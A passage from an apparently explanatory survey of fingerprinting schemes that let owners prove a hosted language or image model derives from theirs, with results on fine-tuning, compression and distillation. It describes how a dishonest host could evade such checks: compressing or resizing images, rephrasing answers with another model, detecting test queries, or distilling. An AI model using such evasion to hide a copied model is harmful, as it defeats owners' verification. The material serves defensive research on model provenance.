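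| Six fine-tuned versions | 0% to 49% | 31% to 67% | 43% to 89% |
| Another model rephrases the answers | 84% | 78% | – |
| JPEG compression of the picture | 0% | 18% | – |
| Resizing the picture | 0% | 23% | – |

SIF does better than PLA in every comparison except rephrasing. Its main weakness is that it relies on an image, which a host can alter. The host can lightly compress and resize every upload with little effect on customers, and doesn't have to recognise which uploads are tests.

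A match rate of 18% would give 36 matches on SIF's 200 queries, which would be convincing if independent models almost never matched. Zhao and colleagues report no matches on unrelated models, but they set the thresholds to prevent such matches, so this is weak evidence about false alarms. An owner would need to test SIF on many unrelated models that weren't used to set the thresholds.

SIF's queries are probably also easier to detect than these results suggest. When GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, judged whether each exchange was a test, it flagged only 4% of SIF's exchanges, compared with 86% of PLA's. But this check and the small-model attack mainly detect odd prompts and answers, which SIF avoids by design. A host that knows the scheme could make its own altered pictures and train a detector on the pixels or on the stolen model's internal values.

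### Ordinary prompts for text models

SIF's search depends on pixels, so it does not carry over directly to models that accept only text. ZeroPrint, one of the schemes Wu and colleagues compared with TCF, rewords prompts without changing their meaning and measures how the model's answers shift, much as ModelDiff compares an image model's answers before and after an alteration. ZeroPrint's average AUC was 0.913, higher than ProFLingo's but lower than TCF's. It needs many related prompts. It also has to convert the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, so the result is harder to explain to a judge than a count of matching labels.

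Other researchers have trained classifiers to recognise models by the style of their answers. These classifiers can use ordinary questions, but they only choose from a fixed list of known models, so they misidentify any model outside it.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) and *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* describe the latest schemes that use natural prompts for text models. These schemes train the owner's signature into the model before release, as a watermark does.

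### Integrity tests

ESF and RESF, two schemes from 2025, adapt sensitive queries to language models. They search for prompts where a small change to the weights is likely to change the model's next token.

Random sampling makes such a test harder, because an untouched model can also give different answers. Suppose the original model continues a prompt with "red" 51% of the time and with "blue" otherwise, while an altered version says "red" 40% of the time. A single "blue" answer does not show which version produced it. Even after 100 repetitions, the expected difference of 11 percentage points is only about two standard deviations, so the customer needs more repetitions or several prompts. ESF allows for this randomness by comparing the service's answers with the set of answers that the original model can give.

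A host can also look for prompts that produce a near-tie between tokens. If the service always returns the most likely token, the theorem on sensitive queries applies to these prompts as it does to images.

### Models trained on another model's answers

The evaluations of RoFL, TCF and SIF give no evidence that a fingerprint can identify a language model distilled from another through its public interface. Tsai and colleagues exclude distillation from what RoFL protects against. Wu and colleagues list fine-tuned, pruned and compressed models as derived models, but not distilled ones, and the SIF experiments cover only compressed and fine-tuned copies.

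Prompts like RoFL's will probably fail to identify distilled language models, because a student model learns only from the teacher's answers to ordinary requests. IPGuard misses many extracted image classifiers for the same reason. Natural images that the original classifier gets wrong worked better, so an owner could try questions that a language model gets wrong. But Kim and colleagues found that unrelated language models also share many wrong answers, so a distilled model would have to share noticeably more of them with its teacher than unrelated models do.

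Tsai and colleagues expect distillation to take about as much computing power as training the original model. That may be true if the student model starts from random weights, but a rival can use far less by starting from a public model that is already trained. The student then derives from both its teacher and that base model, and a fingerprint may identify only the base.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) describes a method that needs access to a model's internal values. It compares these values for harmful and harmless requests, and the average difference gives a direction that is similar in related models. In one test, the method assigned all 76 fine-tuned, merged or compressed models to the correct family.

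Xu and Sheng also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its own larger model. Its similarity to four other descendants of Llama 3.1 was between 0.53 and 0.63, while independently trained models had similarities close to zero. The fingerprint therefore still linked the model to Llama, the source of its weights. Xu and Sheng did not compare it with DeepSeek's larger model, so the result doesn't show whether that model left a trace as well.

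An owner who expects distillation can watermark the text that the service returns. Tsai and colleagues cite research in which such a watermark was detectable in a student model even when only 5% of the student's training texts carried it. The owner must add the watermark before anyone copies the answers, so this method cannot show where a student came from if the teacher's answers had no watermark.
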